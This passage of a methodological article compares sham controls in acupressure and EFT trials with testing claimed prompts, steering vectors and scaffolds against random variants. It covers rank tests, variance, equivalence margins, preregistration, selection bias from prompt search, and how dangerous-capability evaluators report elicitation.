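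In a trial with chemotherapy patients in Seoul, for instance, one group wore a wristband that pressed constantly on the recommended point, while the sham group had an irrelevant point pressed by hand from time to time. The wristband group had less vomiting, but the location, the constant pressure or the band itself could explain the difference. None of the 66 trials checked whether patients had guessed which treatment they were getting, and more than half used subjective outcomes, which such guesses can influence most easily.

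The remedy is dose matching, which makes the sham equal to the real treatment in length, strength, cost and anything else that might affect the result, except the feature under test. Tan and colleagues advise that in trials of particular points, the two groups should differ only in the points. But they also recommend little or no pressure on sham points, to avoid setting off the sensation that practitioners associate with effective treatment. A trial that followed both recommendations would change the location and the pressure together, so nobody could tell which one mattered.

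Matching is also difficult when proponents count the patient's expectations as part of the treatment. Schwarz and Stapleton (2026), in *Theoretical and clinical insights into the psychological mechanisms and active ingredients*, list seven active ingredients of EFT, including acupressure points, gradual exposure to the distressing memory, and hope and positive expectations. Critics make what they call the "purple hat" argument, that a therapy's proponents can add a useless novelty to established methods and then credit the novelty with the results. Schwarz and Stapleton reply that EFT's ingredients may work together in a way that the same ingredients do not in other therapies.

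The points may contribute something only in combination with the exposure, the encouraging words and the hope, but a good sham would still reveal their effect. The control group would receive the same combination with only the points changed, so if the points matter, the group with the real ones should still do better. This comparison works only if both groups are equally hopeful, whether or not hope counts as an ingredient.

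### The same ladder for prompts

A tester can build a similar ladder for a prompt. The table compares a claimed prompt with five alternatives. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model reads.

| Alternative | Roughly equivalent to | What it keeps | What it shows if the claimed prompt does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same instructions, reordered | Same points, random order | Wording, content and length | The order matters |
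| Paraphrase | Other real points | Meaning and approximate length | The exact wording matters |
| Unrelated text of equal length | Non-acupressure points | Length and ordinary language | Something about the content or wording matters |
| Random tokens | Tapping a doll | Length | The prompt beats gibberish |
| No prompt | Doing nothing | The model and the questions | The prompt helps |

Another activity, the fifth rung for tapping, corresponds to a different prompting technique, such as a plain instruction to work step by step.

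Both errors can occur with text. Paraphrases keep the meaning, so they will do as well as the original if the benefit comes from the meaning. That result would refute a claim about exact wording, but it wouldn't show that the instructions are useless. Random tokens can cause the opposite error. If gibberish lowers the model's score, almost any sensible prompt will beat it.

Reordering can also produce weak shams. Six instructions have 720 possible orders, but if one of them is "now check the answer you have just given", many of the orders make no sense. A seller who claims only that one sensible order is better than another could fairly ask the tester to exclude the nonsensical ones.

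To match the dose, prompt variants should first be the same length as the original, since even a row of full stops can raise a small model's score. They should also use the same language, answer format and number of worked examples, unless the claim concerns one of these. The length of the model's answers may matter too, because a prompt that gets the model to write a page of reasoning also makes it do more computation. If the claim is that the wording improves the score, the variants should ask for equally long reasoning.

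The choice of pool can change the verdict. Suppose a model scores 60% with no prompt and 69% with the claimed prompt. It averages 55% with random tokens, 64% with unrelated text and 69% with paraphrases. Without any arithmetic error, the seller could use random tokens and announce a specific effect of 14 points, while a critic who used paraphrases would find none.

The seller's claim should determine which pool of variants the tester uses. If the seller claims that the exact wording matters, the tester should use paraphrases, and if the seller credits the order of the instructions, the tester should shuffle them. If the seller claims to have a special method of composing prompts, as Callahan did for tapping sequences, the variants should be prompts for the same task assembled at random from ordinary instructions. When the claim is vague, the tester can ask the seller which changes to the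 prompt would destroy the benefit, and a seller who cannot name any hasn't made a claim about formulation.

The two sides should agree on the pool of variants and the rule for drawing from it before anyone sees the results. Afterwards, a seller who dislikes the results can argue that the variants contained the active ingredient, and a critic who dislikes them can argue that the variants were too weak. An article on Science-Based Medicine, a website critical of alternative medicine, similarly calls for EFT researchers to register their plans in advance. It cites a meta-analysis of homeopathy in which the apparent benefit disappeared once the analysis included only preregistered trials.

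If people can't agree on one pool of variants, they can use two. Some medical trials already combine different kinds of control. One registered study, listed in the trial database MedPath, planned to divide 105 menopausal women equally between emotional freedom techniques (EFT), sham EFT and a control group. Adding a second pool to a prompt test takes only some extra computing, and the two comparisons together can be more informative than either alone. For example, if a prompt beats unrelated text but not its own paraphrases, the instructions are useful but their exact wording adds nothing.

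## How many random variants, and what statistical test

Once both sides have agreed on a pool of variants, the tester needs to draw more than one. Suppose the variants in a pool average 68% on a set of questions, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the claimed prompt is no different from the rest. It will still beat a single random variant about half the time, and about one time in seven it will score at least 3 points higher.

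### Counting the variants that do as well

The rank test compares the claimed technique with many variants at once:

1. Draw B variants at random from the pool.
2. Score the claimed technique and all B variants on the same questions, with the same settings and the same number of runs.
3. Count the variants that score at least as high as the claimed technique. Call this number b.
4. Compute p = (1 + b) / (B + 1).

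If there is nothing special about the claimed wording, the claimed technique and its B variants are B + 1 draws from one pool, and the technique is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The probability that b or fewer variants finish ahead of it is therefore (1 + b) / (B + 1). The scores don't have to follow any particular distribution.

In the example from the beginning, the claimed prompt scored 69%. If the tester draws 99 variants that average 68% with a standard deviation of 2 points, the claimed prompt is half a standard deviation above the average. If the scores are also roughly bell-shaped, about 30 of the 99 variants will match or beat it. That gives p = 31/100 = 0.31, so a random wording would do this well nearly a third of the time. To reach the usual threshold of 0.05, the claimed prompt would need a score of about 71.3%, so that no more than four variants matched or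 beat it.

With B random variants, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 variants and reaching 0.01 takes at least 99. With only 19, the claimed technique has to beat every variant to reach 0.05, and a technique that really is better than 98% of the pool would do that only 68% of the time. With 99, the same technique could lose to as many as four variants and still reach 0.05, so it would succeed about 95% of the time.

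Many researchers leave out the two ones and divide b by B. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that this usually produces too many false positives. With 20 variants, for example, a technique that loses to one of them gets a p-value of 1/20 = 0.05, but a technique with no real advantage does at least that well 2 times in 21, or nearly 10% of the time. Worse, a technique that beats every variant gets a p-value of zero. In genetics, researchers may test 30,000 genes with 1,000 random draws each. About 30 genes would then get a p-value of exactly zero even if none of them had any effect, and no correction for the number of tests could remove them. Testing a large catalogue of prompts would create the same problem.

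Testers who use more than one pool need more variants, because each extra comparison adds another chance of a false positive. *STEERCHECK* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) compared a steering vector with three kinds of random vector and required p < 0.01 after correcting for the three comparisons. It began with 100 random vectors of each kind, but the smallest possible corrected p-value was then 3/101, or about 0.03, so no steering vector could have passed. The final test used 320 of each kind.

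The pool of possible variants can also be too small for the test. Three instructions have only six possible orders, so the claimed order has five alternatives and the best possible p-value is 1/6. Four instructions give 23 alternatives, and to pass, the claimed order would have to beat all or nearly all of the variants drawn from them.

### What the test assumes about the draw

The rank test assumes that, if the claimed wording has no special effect, it could just as well have been one of the random draws, a condition statisticians call exchangeability. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula is exact under a condition of this kind, provided the draws differ from one another and from the original. If the tester may draw the same variant twice, the formula gives a p-value that is slightly too high. Phipson and Smyth calculate that with 1,000 possible variants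 it overstates a p-value of 0.05 by only about 2%.

Other departures from the test's assumption matter more. A tester who discards variants that look silly changes the pool, so any exclusions should follow a rule set before anyone sees the scores. A seller who tried many prompts and kept the one that did best on these same questions has also broken the assumption, a problem that arises with any technique found by search. Making 99 light edits of the same five texts provides little more information than the five texts alone.

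Asking a language model to reword the claimed prompt is the most convenient way to make variants, but it also breaks the assumption, because each variant is then a copy that may have lost something in the rewording. Yang and colleagues warn that machine-made paraphrases may not fully preserve meaning. In their bias tests this made a real effect harder to detect, but in a rank test it would favour the claimed prompt, because damaged copies would probably score lower. Rewording can also have the opposite effect. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) found that questions paraphrased by a language model sometimes raised the scores of open-weight models, perhaps because the paraphrases used more standard language.

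A fairer method is to write down what the claimed prompt is supposed to tell the model, then have people or models who have never seen that prompt write their own versions from the description. The claimed prompt is then one version among many.

### Questions, runs and wordings

A score can change for three reasons: the tester might have picked easier questions, the model might have answered the same questions differently on another run, or another wording might have suited it better. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives a formula for how much each contributes to the uncertainty of an average score. Leaving out the terms for the choice of model, scorer and settings, the variance of an average over N questions, V wordings and R runs of each combination is roughly:

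questions/N + wordings/V + (questions × wordings)/(N × V) + runs/(N × V × R)

The numerator of each fraction is the variance from that source. The third term is there because a wording may help on some questions and hurt on others.

| What the tester adds | What it averages out | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| More questions | Easy or hard questions, and randomness in the answers | The effect of the wording |
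| More runs | Randomness in the answers | The questions and the wording |
| More wordings | The effect of any one wording, and randomness in the answers | Easy or hard questions |

Adding questions does not shrink the wordings/V term. With enough questions, a seller can show with high confidence that a prompt is one point better than the average variant, even if 30 of the 99 variants beat the average by as much. This can easily mislead buyers, or the seller. Messing found a similar problem with data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Messing had language models do the judging instead, and calculated 95% confidence intervals from a single judge and a single wording of its instructions. With 2,000 matches, the intervals contained the average over all judges and wordings only 78% of the time. Adding matches made this worse, because the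 intervals narrowed around the result for that one judge and wording.

Extra runs have the same limit. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) points out that the effects of a particular prompt on a particular model are consistent across runs, so repetition cannot average them out. Repetition also doesn't remove the variance that comes from the choice of questions. On a coding test, *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) estimated that 59% to 95% of the variance, depending on the model, lies between questions rather than between runs (intraclass correlations of 0.59 to 0.95). Even unlimited runs would therefore remove at most 41% of the variance for the least consistent model and 5% for the most consistent.

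Extra runs are much more useful when every prompt is tested on the same questions, because most of the variation in question difficulty then cancels out. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared pairs of models this way and found that most of the remaining noise usually came from randomness in the answers. On a programming test with 164 questions, two models had to differ by about 11 points for a significant result if the analysis ignored that they had answered the same questions. Matching the answers by question reduced this to 8 points, and averaging many runs as well reduced it to between 2 and 4.

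The same arithmetic applies to the 99 variants, whose scores have a standard deviation of 2 points. Suppose randomness in the answers alone would produce a standard deviation of 1.6 points. Because variances add, the standard deviation due to wording is only 1.2 points (1.6² + 1.2² = 2²). With several hundred variants and one run each, a claimed prompt would need a true advantage of about 4.6 points over the average variant to have an 80% chance of reaching p = 0.05. Running the claimed prompt and every variant four times would lower that to about 3 points. More runs could lower it to about 2 points but no further, because the real differences between wordings would remain.

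How much scores vary with wording depends on the model and the pool of wordings. Across six multiple-choice tests, Romanou and colleagues found that the best and worst kinds of paraphrase differed by an average of 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.7 points for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. They ran each version only once, so some of this difference is randomness in the answers. Messing found that four wordings of the instructions for a well-known multiple-choice test scored between 83.9% and 85.3%, and that wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance. He had excluded a fifth wording, which didn't ask for a letter as the answer and so led to many responses being cut off. Scoring those responses as wrong would have raised wording's share of the variance to 70%.

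One broken variant like that barely affects a rank test, which counts it as one variant below the claimed prompt no matter how low it scores.

The result of even a good rank test applies only to the questions tested. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of the second are less certain, and two models can differ significantly on the first but not on the second. Buyers of a prompt will normally want to use it on their own questions, so they need evidence about the wider population, from a test with enough questions to represent their intended use.

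### When the test finds no difference

A claimed prompt with a p-value of 0.31 might still have a real advantage over its random variants that the test was too small to detect. A test's power is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80%.

The power of the 2005 tapping trial is easy to estimate. With 33 people per group and a two-sided threshold of 0.05, the difference that Pignotti had an 80% chance of detecting was

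(1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/33) ≈ 0.69 standard deviations,

or about 0.70 with a correction for the small sample. If people's final distress ratings had a standard deviation of 2 points, for instance, that would be about 1.4 points on the distress scale. She also had everyone's starting ratings, which may have helped her to detect a somewhat smaller difference.

Suppose Voice Technology really worked for 97% of people, as Callahan claimed. The trial would have had at least an 80% chance of detecting the difference only if random sequences worked for no more than 73 to 75% of people. With an exact test, which is safer when there are so few failures, that limit drops to about 68%. If random sequences worked for 85% of people, the trial would more likely than not have missed Voice Technology's 12-point advantage.

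The trial is good evidence against the right sequence producing most of the benefit. Distress fell by about 6 points in the radio studies, and the trial would very probably have detected a gap that large if random sequences had done nothing. It is much weaker evidence against the right sequence adding a small benefit. In the largest analyses of acupuncture, real and sham needling differed by around 0.2 standard deviations, and a trial would need nearly 400 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

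Pignotti compared 33 diagnosed sequences with 33 random ones, and testers can do the same with prompts if the seller claims to have a method for composing them. They ask the seller for several prompts, draw the same number at random and compare the average scores. To get a p-value, they shuffle the labels "method" and "random" many times, count the shuffles that produce a difference at least as large as the real one, and apply the same formula as before. With 33 prompts of each kind and a standard deviation of 2 points, this test has an 80% chance of detecting an average advantage of about 1.4 points. A single prompt with an advantage that small would probably fail the rank test.

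The choice of score also affects power. In simulations by Yang and colleagues, counting changed answers detected moderate effects hardly more often than chance, while measuring changes in the model's probability for each answer detected them reliably. Not every company lets users see these probabilities, though.

Small tests can also overstate a technique's benefit, because only a large, lucky gain will look convincing. In *Sticks and Stones*, Joshi, Sharma and colleagues re-examined the claim that adding emotional language to a prompt improves accuracy by 8 to 115%. The original estimate came from 13 to 20 questions and did not hold up with 200 to 1,319 questions per comparison.

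### Supporting "no better than random"

To show that a technique is no better than random, the tester needs an equivalence test. The two sides first agree on a margin, which is the smallest advantage they would care about. The tester then checks whether the data rule out an advantage that large. With a 5% risk of error, the condition is:

measured advantage + 1.645 × standard error < margin

(A full equivalence test also checks that the technique is not worse than random by more than the margin, but a buyer seldom needs to know that.)

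Suppose the margin is 3 points and the claimed prompt scores 1 point more than the average variant. If the standard error is 2 points, the upper limit is 4.3, so the true advantage could still exceed the margin. If the standard error is 0.5, the upper limit is 1.8, and the tester can say that the wording adds too little to matter. In this second case the advantage is also significantly greater than zero, which is compatible with that conclusion because a real effect can be smaller than the margin.

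Joshi and colleagues had enough data to support such a claim. In 28,000 trials on five leading models from 2026, they compared positive with negative emotional language and also tested neutral prompts. The positive prompts did better by 0.04 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.34 to +0.42. That rules out a difference of more than about half a point, whereas earlier research reported differences of 2 to 5 points.

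Pignotti's trial could not have supported such a claim. Even if the two groups had tied, the upper limit on Voice Technology's advantage would have been about 0.4 standard deviations. In the review of 37 trials, real acupuncture beat sham by slightly less than that, and many patients would consider a benefit of that size worth having.

The experimenter has to set the margin before seeing the results. Otherwise, a critic could choose one just large enough to declare the technique worthless, or a seller could choose one too small for any test to satisfy. The cost of using the prompt is a sensible guide. If the prompt would have to add 3 points to justify its cost, the margin is 3 points.

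Luo and colleagues wanted a steering vector to make models correct users who were wrong without contradicting users who were right. They set a margin in advance, accepting a loss of at most 10 percentage points in correct answers to users who were right. One model's rate rose by 3.1 points, with a lower limit of −6.3, so it passed. With only 64 facts in the test, the same data would have failed a 5-point margin.

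### Preregistration, blinded scoring and positive controls

The published preregistration should give the pool, the rule for drawing from it, the number of variants, the questions, the number of runs, the scoring method, the reasons for excluding a run, the threshold and any margin. Otherwise a tester who doesn't like the result can change one of these and try again. With five independent scoring methods, for example, a technique with no specific effect has a 23% chance of reaching p = 0.05 on at least one of them. Adding variants until the p-value drops below 0.05 also raises the chance of a false positive.

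Researchers can still add analyses that weren't in their plan. Luo and colleagues thought of their most interesting analysis after seeing the results, so they reported it as post hoc and left the original verdict unchanged. They also kept the records of failed and abandoned runs so that readers could check that they hadn't repeated the test until it worked.

Someone who will not do the scoring should remove the prompts, give each output a code number and shuffle all the outputs together, so that the scorers' expectations don't affect the result. The outputs may still reveal which prompt produced them, for instance if the claimed prompt makes the model end every answer with a summary. Asking scorers to guess which outputs came from the claimed prompt will show whether this has happened.

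Scores still depend on the choice of judge when a language model replaces human scorers. In a safety test that Messing analysed, the choice of judge model accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and disagreements between judges about particular answers accounted for another 16.7%. Luo and colleagues planned to use an automatic judge but first checked it against three human raters. It scored 0.56 on a measure of agreement, below the 0.80 they had required, so they based their main conclusions on the human ratings. A poor judge adds noise, which makes a real specific effect harder to find, and it may also give higher scores to the style that one prompt happens to produce.

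A test may fail to detect a real effect because the questions are too easy, the judge is too inconsistent or the variants are too similar to the original. Running the same test on a positive control, a technique already known to have a specific effect, helps check for this. If the test misses that effect too, its failure to find one in the claimed technique is very weak evidence that the technique has none.

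As a deliberately obvious positive control, Yang and colleagues swapped a patient's gender and asked the model whether the patient was male. The smaller of their two models changed its answer 87% of the time, 84 percentage points more often than after a paraphrase. For a negative control, which should have no effect, they made the patient one year older. Four of their five measures showed no significant effect, and the fifth just reached significance, at p = 0.046.

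Detecting an 84-point effect shows that the procedure works, but not that it could detect an effect of 2 or 3 points. The positive control should be about as strong as the effect in dispute. For prompts, a tester can make one by taking an ordinary variant that scores 68% on 400 questions and inserting the correct answer into 50 of them, chosen at random. The model would have got about 16 of those wrong, so its score should rise by about 4 points. If the test can't distinguish this altered variant from the rest of the pool, it couldn't have detected a claimed prompt with a 4-point advantage either.

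Pignotti had no positive control, and it is hard to see what she could have used, since nobody had shown that any tapping sequence works better than another. Distress fell in both groups, so her scale could detect improvement, but it may not have been able to distinguish a good treatment from a slightly better one.

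## Techniques found by search, and the elicitation of a model's best performance

People usually try many prompts, or have a program write and score many, and keep the best. It isn't fair to compare that prompt with the average random variant because, unlike the variants, it was chosen for its performance.

Suppose someone draws K prompts at random from a pool whose scores follow a bell curve. The best of them will beat the pool's average by an expected

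∫ x · K · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(K−1) dx

standard deviations, where φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x and Φ(x) is the probability that a draw falls below x. (For the best draw to be x, one of the K draws has to land at x and the other K − 1 have to fall below it.)

| Prompts tried | Expected lead of the best, in standard deviations | Lead if the standard deviation is 2 points |
|---|---|---|
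| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 3.1 points |
| 100 | 2.5 | 5.0 points |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 6.5 points |

The best of 100 random prompts therefore looks 5 points better than average even if nobody knows what makes a good prompt. This assumes the candidates are independent. A hundred small edits of one prompt would vary less, so the best would stand out less. A rank test won't detect this problem. If a tester takes the winner's score from the search and compares it with 99 new variants on the same questions, the winner will reach p = 0.05 about 97% of the time.

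### How much of the lead is real

Some of the winner's 5-point lead is luck. In the earlier example, real differences between wordings had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, and randomness in the model's answers raised the total standard deviation to 2. Wording accounts for 36% of the variance (1.2²/2²), so on average 36% of the lead, or 1.8 points, will remain when the model answers again. If the search had used enough runs to remove the randomness, the best of 100 wordings would have had a smaller but entirely real lead of 3 points.

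Using more questions in the search helps in the same way. In experiments for *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), a prompt optimiser called MIPROv2 chose an instruction using either 16 questions or a larger set, with nearly the same candidates in both cases. On one benchmark, the larger set raised the real gain on new questions from 5.8 to 11.4 points and cut the search's overestimate of that gain from 5.5 points to 0.7. Ties were common with 16 questions. In some runs, six to nine candidates shared the best score, and MIPROv2 kept the first.

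Sometimes a prompt found by search owes its whole lead over the starting prompt to luck. *SPLICE* (2026) describes a program that improves prompts through repeated small changes. In one experiment, the winning prompt scored 59.9% on the questions that guided the search, and the starting prompt scored 54.0%. On new questions, the winner scored 56.3% and the starting prompt 56.2%, so the lead fell from 5.9 points to 0.1. The winner's own score fell by only 3.6 points, which understates the lost lead because the new questions were easier for the starting prompt.

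Picking the best prompt after seeing the test scores causes the same error. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) checked whether an optimiser of prompts for detecting toxic text had discarded better prompts than the ones it returned. The best of each run's 5 to 17 candidates seemed to beat the returned prompt by 2.1 points. But when the experimenters picked the best candidate on half the test questions and scored it on the other half, it did 0.1 points worse than the returned prompt.

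Selection can also find prompts that do better on new questions. In *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026), the chosen prompts beat the average candidate by a median of 1.7 points on questions the search had not used. However, the search scores were a poor guide to how the candidates ranked on the test. Across 34 combinations of model and benchmark, the median correlation between search and test scores was 0.20, and the correlation was positive in only 21.

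A real lead can be mistaken for luck. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tuned prompts for eleven models, and the best prompt from a random search scored 3.06 points above their reference on maths questions. They describe this lead as optimism, but their reference weights all the shortlisted prompts almost equally, so it is close to an average. When they chose the winner on half the questions and scored it on the other half, it still led by 2.25 points. Luck therefore explains less than a point of the original lead, and the rest is the expected gap between a good prompt and an average one.

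### The same search for both sides

Testing on new questions removes the luck, but the winner keeps its other advantage. It is still 1.8 points better than the average variant, and on new questions it would pass the rank test about one time in five. Its wording really is better than average, but a buyer could have found one as good by trying 100 random prompts. If the seller claims to have a method for finding good prompts, the random variants need a search too:

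1. Give both sides the same search budget, which means the same number of candidates, the same selection questions and the same number of runs.
2. Let each side pick its best candidate using only those questions.
3. Fix both choices, then test the two winners once on new questions.

The test has to happen only once, because a side that changes its prompt after seeing the result and tries again is using the test questions for selection. The budget also has to include prompts that someone tried by hand and discarded.

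*Strings from the Library of Babel* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used a similar design, with 160 random strings, 160 candidates from an optimiser, 64 examples for selection and a separate test.

One run of each search is a small sample, because either could have done well by chance. A tester can repeat the whole random search at least 19 times and see where the claimed method's winner ranks among the random winners.

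Unequal searches can also favour the random variants. If a seller wrote one prompt from a theory and never adjusted it, a critic who beats it with the best of 1,000 random prompts has mostly shown that trying 1,000 prompts helps. A fair test would compare the seller's prompt with random variants that nobody had selected for their performance.

### Random vectors with the same search

Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, gave random steering vectors the same kind of search as their own vectors. They showed models worked examples in English, followed by a question in another language. To help the model switch languages, they ran matching English and foreign texts through it and averaged the differences in its activations to get a "language vector". They then multiplied this vector by a chosen strength and added it to the activations at one layer.

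For each language, they tried all 96 combinations of six layers, four strengths and four choices of which tokens to steer. They used one set of questions to compute the vectors, a second to choose the combination and a third for the final test. If no combination beat the unsteered model on the second set, they left the model unsteered.

The table gives average accuracy on XNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, and MGSM, a set of school maths problems.

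| Test and model | No steering | Random vector | Language vector | Language minus random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI, Llama 3.1 8B | 61.38 | 63.37 | 64.31 | 0.94 |
| XNLI, Qwen2.5 7B | 74.81 | 75.32 | 75.51 | 0.19 |
| XNLI, Qwen2.5 14B | 72.73 | 73.37 | 74.66 | 1.29 |
| MGSM, Llama 3.1 8B | 61.01 | 62.43 | 65.87 | 3.44 |

On XNLI, random vectors produced about 70% of the gain in the two smaller models and a third of it in the largest. Kirtane and Huang expected a small gap between random vectors and the tested ones, because searching over so many settings can partly adapt a random vector to the task. On MGSM, random vectors produced 1.4 points of the 4.9-point gain, so most of the gain was specific to the tested vectors.

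On MGSM, the random vectors had the same length as the language vectors they replaced, but on XNLI they all had a length of 1, whatever the length of the language vector. The XNLI gaps are therefore harder to interpret, because the random and language vectors may have disturbed the model by different amounts. The strength selected for every language on XNLI was also the highest available, which suggests that the search should have included stronger settings.

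For MGSM, a second pool of variants used vectors for the wrong language. The vector for the most similar language averaged 63.59% and the one for the least similar 62.10%, about the same as a random vector. A language's own vector was the best of all 12, or tied for best, in 8 of the 12 languages. If the choice of language made no difference, one would expect that in about one language, or somewhat more because ties were likely with only 84 test questions per language. This is good evidence that the vectors carry something specific to each language, at least for maths problems in this model.

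The search for the language vectors may have been slightly larger than the 96 combinations suggest. Kirtane and Huang also tried computing the vectors from the last token of each text instead of averaging over all the tokens. Those vectors scored 59.92% on MGSM, worse than both random vectors and no steering. If results like this influenced the choice of method, that comparison was part of the search too. The search probably doesn't explain the whole gain, though, because vectors and settings chosen entirely on a different maths dataset still raised accuracy on MGSM from 63.5% to 65.9%.

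### When the aim is the highest score

Evaluators who test models for dangerous capabilities often want to know the most a model can do and care little about a prompt's average effect. In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the UK government's AI Security Institute warns that without elicitation, evaluators may seriously underestimate what skilled or malicious users could achieve. It cites research in which elicitation improved performance by as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

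When the goal is to elicit a model's best performance, a high score is evidence of capability whatever produced it. If a model solves a hard problem after reading a line of gibberish, it can solve the problem. Random variants are therefore additional candidates, and if one of them gets the highest score, the evaluator should report that score.

An elicited score must still reflect the model's ability rather than luck. A model that guesses at random 100 times on four-option questions will almost certainly get each one right at least once. Elicitation therefore needs new test questions, though it doesn't need a sham control. METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recommends improving a model's performance on a development set and then leaving any real failures uncorrected in the final test.

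A sham control is relevant when someone claims that a method is necessary, or that other evaluators got low scores because they didn't use it. METR has faced the second complaint about its estimates of how long a task AI agents can complete. It mostly uses two simple scaffolds (programs that give a model tools and organise its work), and critics suspected that the specialised scaffolds sold with coding models would do much better. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no significant difference. When METR resampled the results, Claude Code beat the simple scaffold in 50.7% of samples with one model, and Codex did so in 14.5% with another. Claude Code and Codex have much more elaborate prompts, including instructions to keep to-do lists, so the extra instructions seem to have added little on these tasks. A modest advantage is still possible, and METR didn't run a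 sham control, since it compared the products with plain alternatives and not with random variants of themselves.

The complaint may be right elsewhere. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models with three scaffolds on a test of general assistant tasks, and found that accuracy differed by up to 28 points between scaffolds for the same model. That figure excludes runs affected by a software fault, and counting them as failures halves it to 14. One scaffold also had different tools, so the difference isn't only in how the scaffolds organised the work. And because the figure is the best of three scores minus the worst, even identical scaffolds would have shown some gap. Still, 14 points is enough that an evaluator who has tried only one scaffold should hesitate to say that a model can't do something.

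### Does it matter why the score is high?

One view is that evaluators don't need sham controls when they are testing whether a model can do something dangerous. An attacker who finds a prompt that works will use it without first testing it against random variants. Finding out which part of a prompt worked also takes time that evaluators could use to try other prompts, which might produce a higher score.

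The opposing view is that evaluators who don't know why a method works will end up keeping steps that don't help. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found that the choice of scaffold changed the number of tokens used per solved task by a factor of up to 40, while success rates for the same model differed by no more than 8 points. An evaluator who kept a token-heavy scaffold because it once came first could be wasting most of those tokens.

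Evaluators also have to decide which techniques to reuse on the next model. The AI Security Institute says that current methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks. In Starace's harder tasks, a scaffold that divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater beat the simplest scaffold with Anthropic's models but not with the others. Kirtane and Huang's vectors transferred well between XNLI and MGSM in one model, but vectors from a third test, MSVAMP, lowered the average XNLI score below the unsteered model's. If a prompt helps only because it adds text, an evaluator can use any text of that length with the next model, but if the wording matters, the evaluator may have to search again.

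The first view is right about high scores, since no control could show that a model is unable to do what it has just done. Low scores are harder to interpret. If a new model fails with last year's best prompt, the model may lack the ability or the prompt may no longer work. Knowing why the prompt worked helps an evaluator tell which. A simpler safeguard is to repeat the search on the new model with plenty of random variants included, which takes more computing but doesn't depend on a theory of why prompts work.

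### What evaluators should report

The fullest recent guidance is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) from NAAIMES (formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes), a group of government bodies from ten jurisdictions. It warns that poor elicitation can lead evaluators to underestimate a model and that overfitting can also distort the result. It recommends three separate sets of questions: two to five questions for informal exploration, 70 to 80% of the total for tuning, and 20 to 30% for the final evaluation.

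Those proportions suit large benchmarks. With 200 questions, only 40 to 60 would remain for the final evaluation, and a score of 60% would have a standard error of 6 to 8 points. A difference of a few points between a claimed prompt and its random variants would be too small to detect. NAAIMES calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of tuning questions usually matters more.

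NAAIMES says that whether every model should get the same prompt depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Scoring should always be the same, but an evaluator looking for each model's best performance may need different prompts. Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization before Evaluation*, argue that giving every model the same unoptimised prompt can mislead, because companies commonly optimise the prompt for each model they use. Searching for each model's prompt separately is fair only if every model gets the same search budget. Otherwise the model whose prompts got more work will tend to look more capable.

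Other guidance focuses on disclosure. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, says developers should at least list the elicitation methods used in each evaluation, including any tools, scaffolding or selection from several attempts. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that without such details, a claim about a model's capability is only a claim about one test configuration.

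Companies have been slow to describe their elicitation methods. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, matched to what potential misusers could do. *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Future of Life Institute, November 2025) compared what eight developers had reported about a recent model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described some of their methods, although OpenAI didn't say which evaluations used its custom scaffolding and prompts. The entries for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud read "Not Mentioned".

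A list of methods doesn't show that the effort was sufficient. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer only 50% on this point because its framework named several techniques but offered no evidence that they matched the efforts of likely attackers. A list also doesn't show how many settings were tried. Readers need the records that NAAIMES recommends keeping of every setting tried, every setting discarded and the reasons for the final choice. With those records, another tester could give random variants the same number of attempts.

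## Prompts against random and irrelevant prompts

Research on prompts rarely includes equal searches, but one of the earliest large comparisons with random text did. In 2023, Lu and colleagues studied separators, the short strings between a text and the label a model gives it. They tested whether random tokens would work as well as what a person would typically write there, such as "Answer:".

### Random strings in older models

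They drew 160 strings at random from each model's vocabulary to use as separators, kept the one that scored best on 64 examples, and tested it on other examples. They mainly compared this method with OPRO, a program that shows a language model earlier separators with their scores and asks it for new ones, also for 160 attempts. The table gives average accuracy on nine tasks, such as telling good film reviews from bad ones, for six of the eight models.

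| Model | "Answer:" | Random string, unselected | Best of 160 random strings | OPRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 50.5 | 46.9 | 62.3 | 62.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 50.3 | 45.1 | 61.5 | 63.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 69.4 | 60.8 | 75.5 | 76.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 68.8 | 60.7 | 75.1 | 75.6 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 74.0 | 73.3 | 75.3 | 75.9 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 65.0 | 61.0 | 66.7 | 65.0 |

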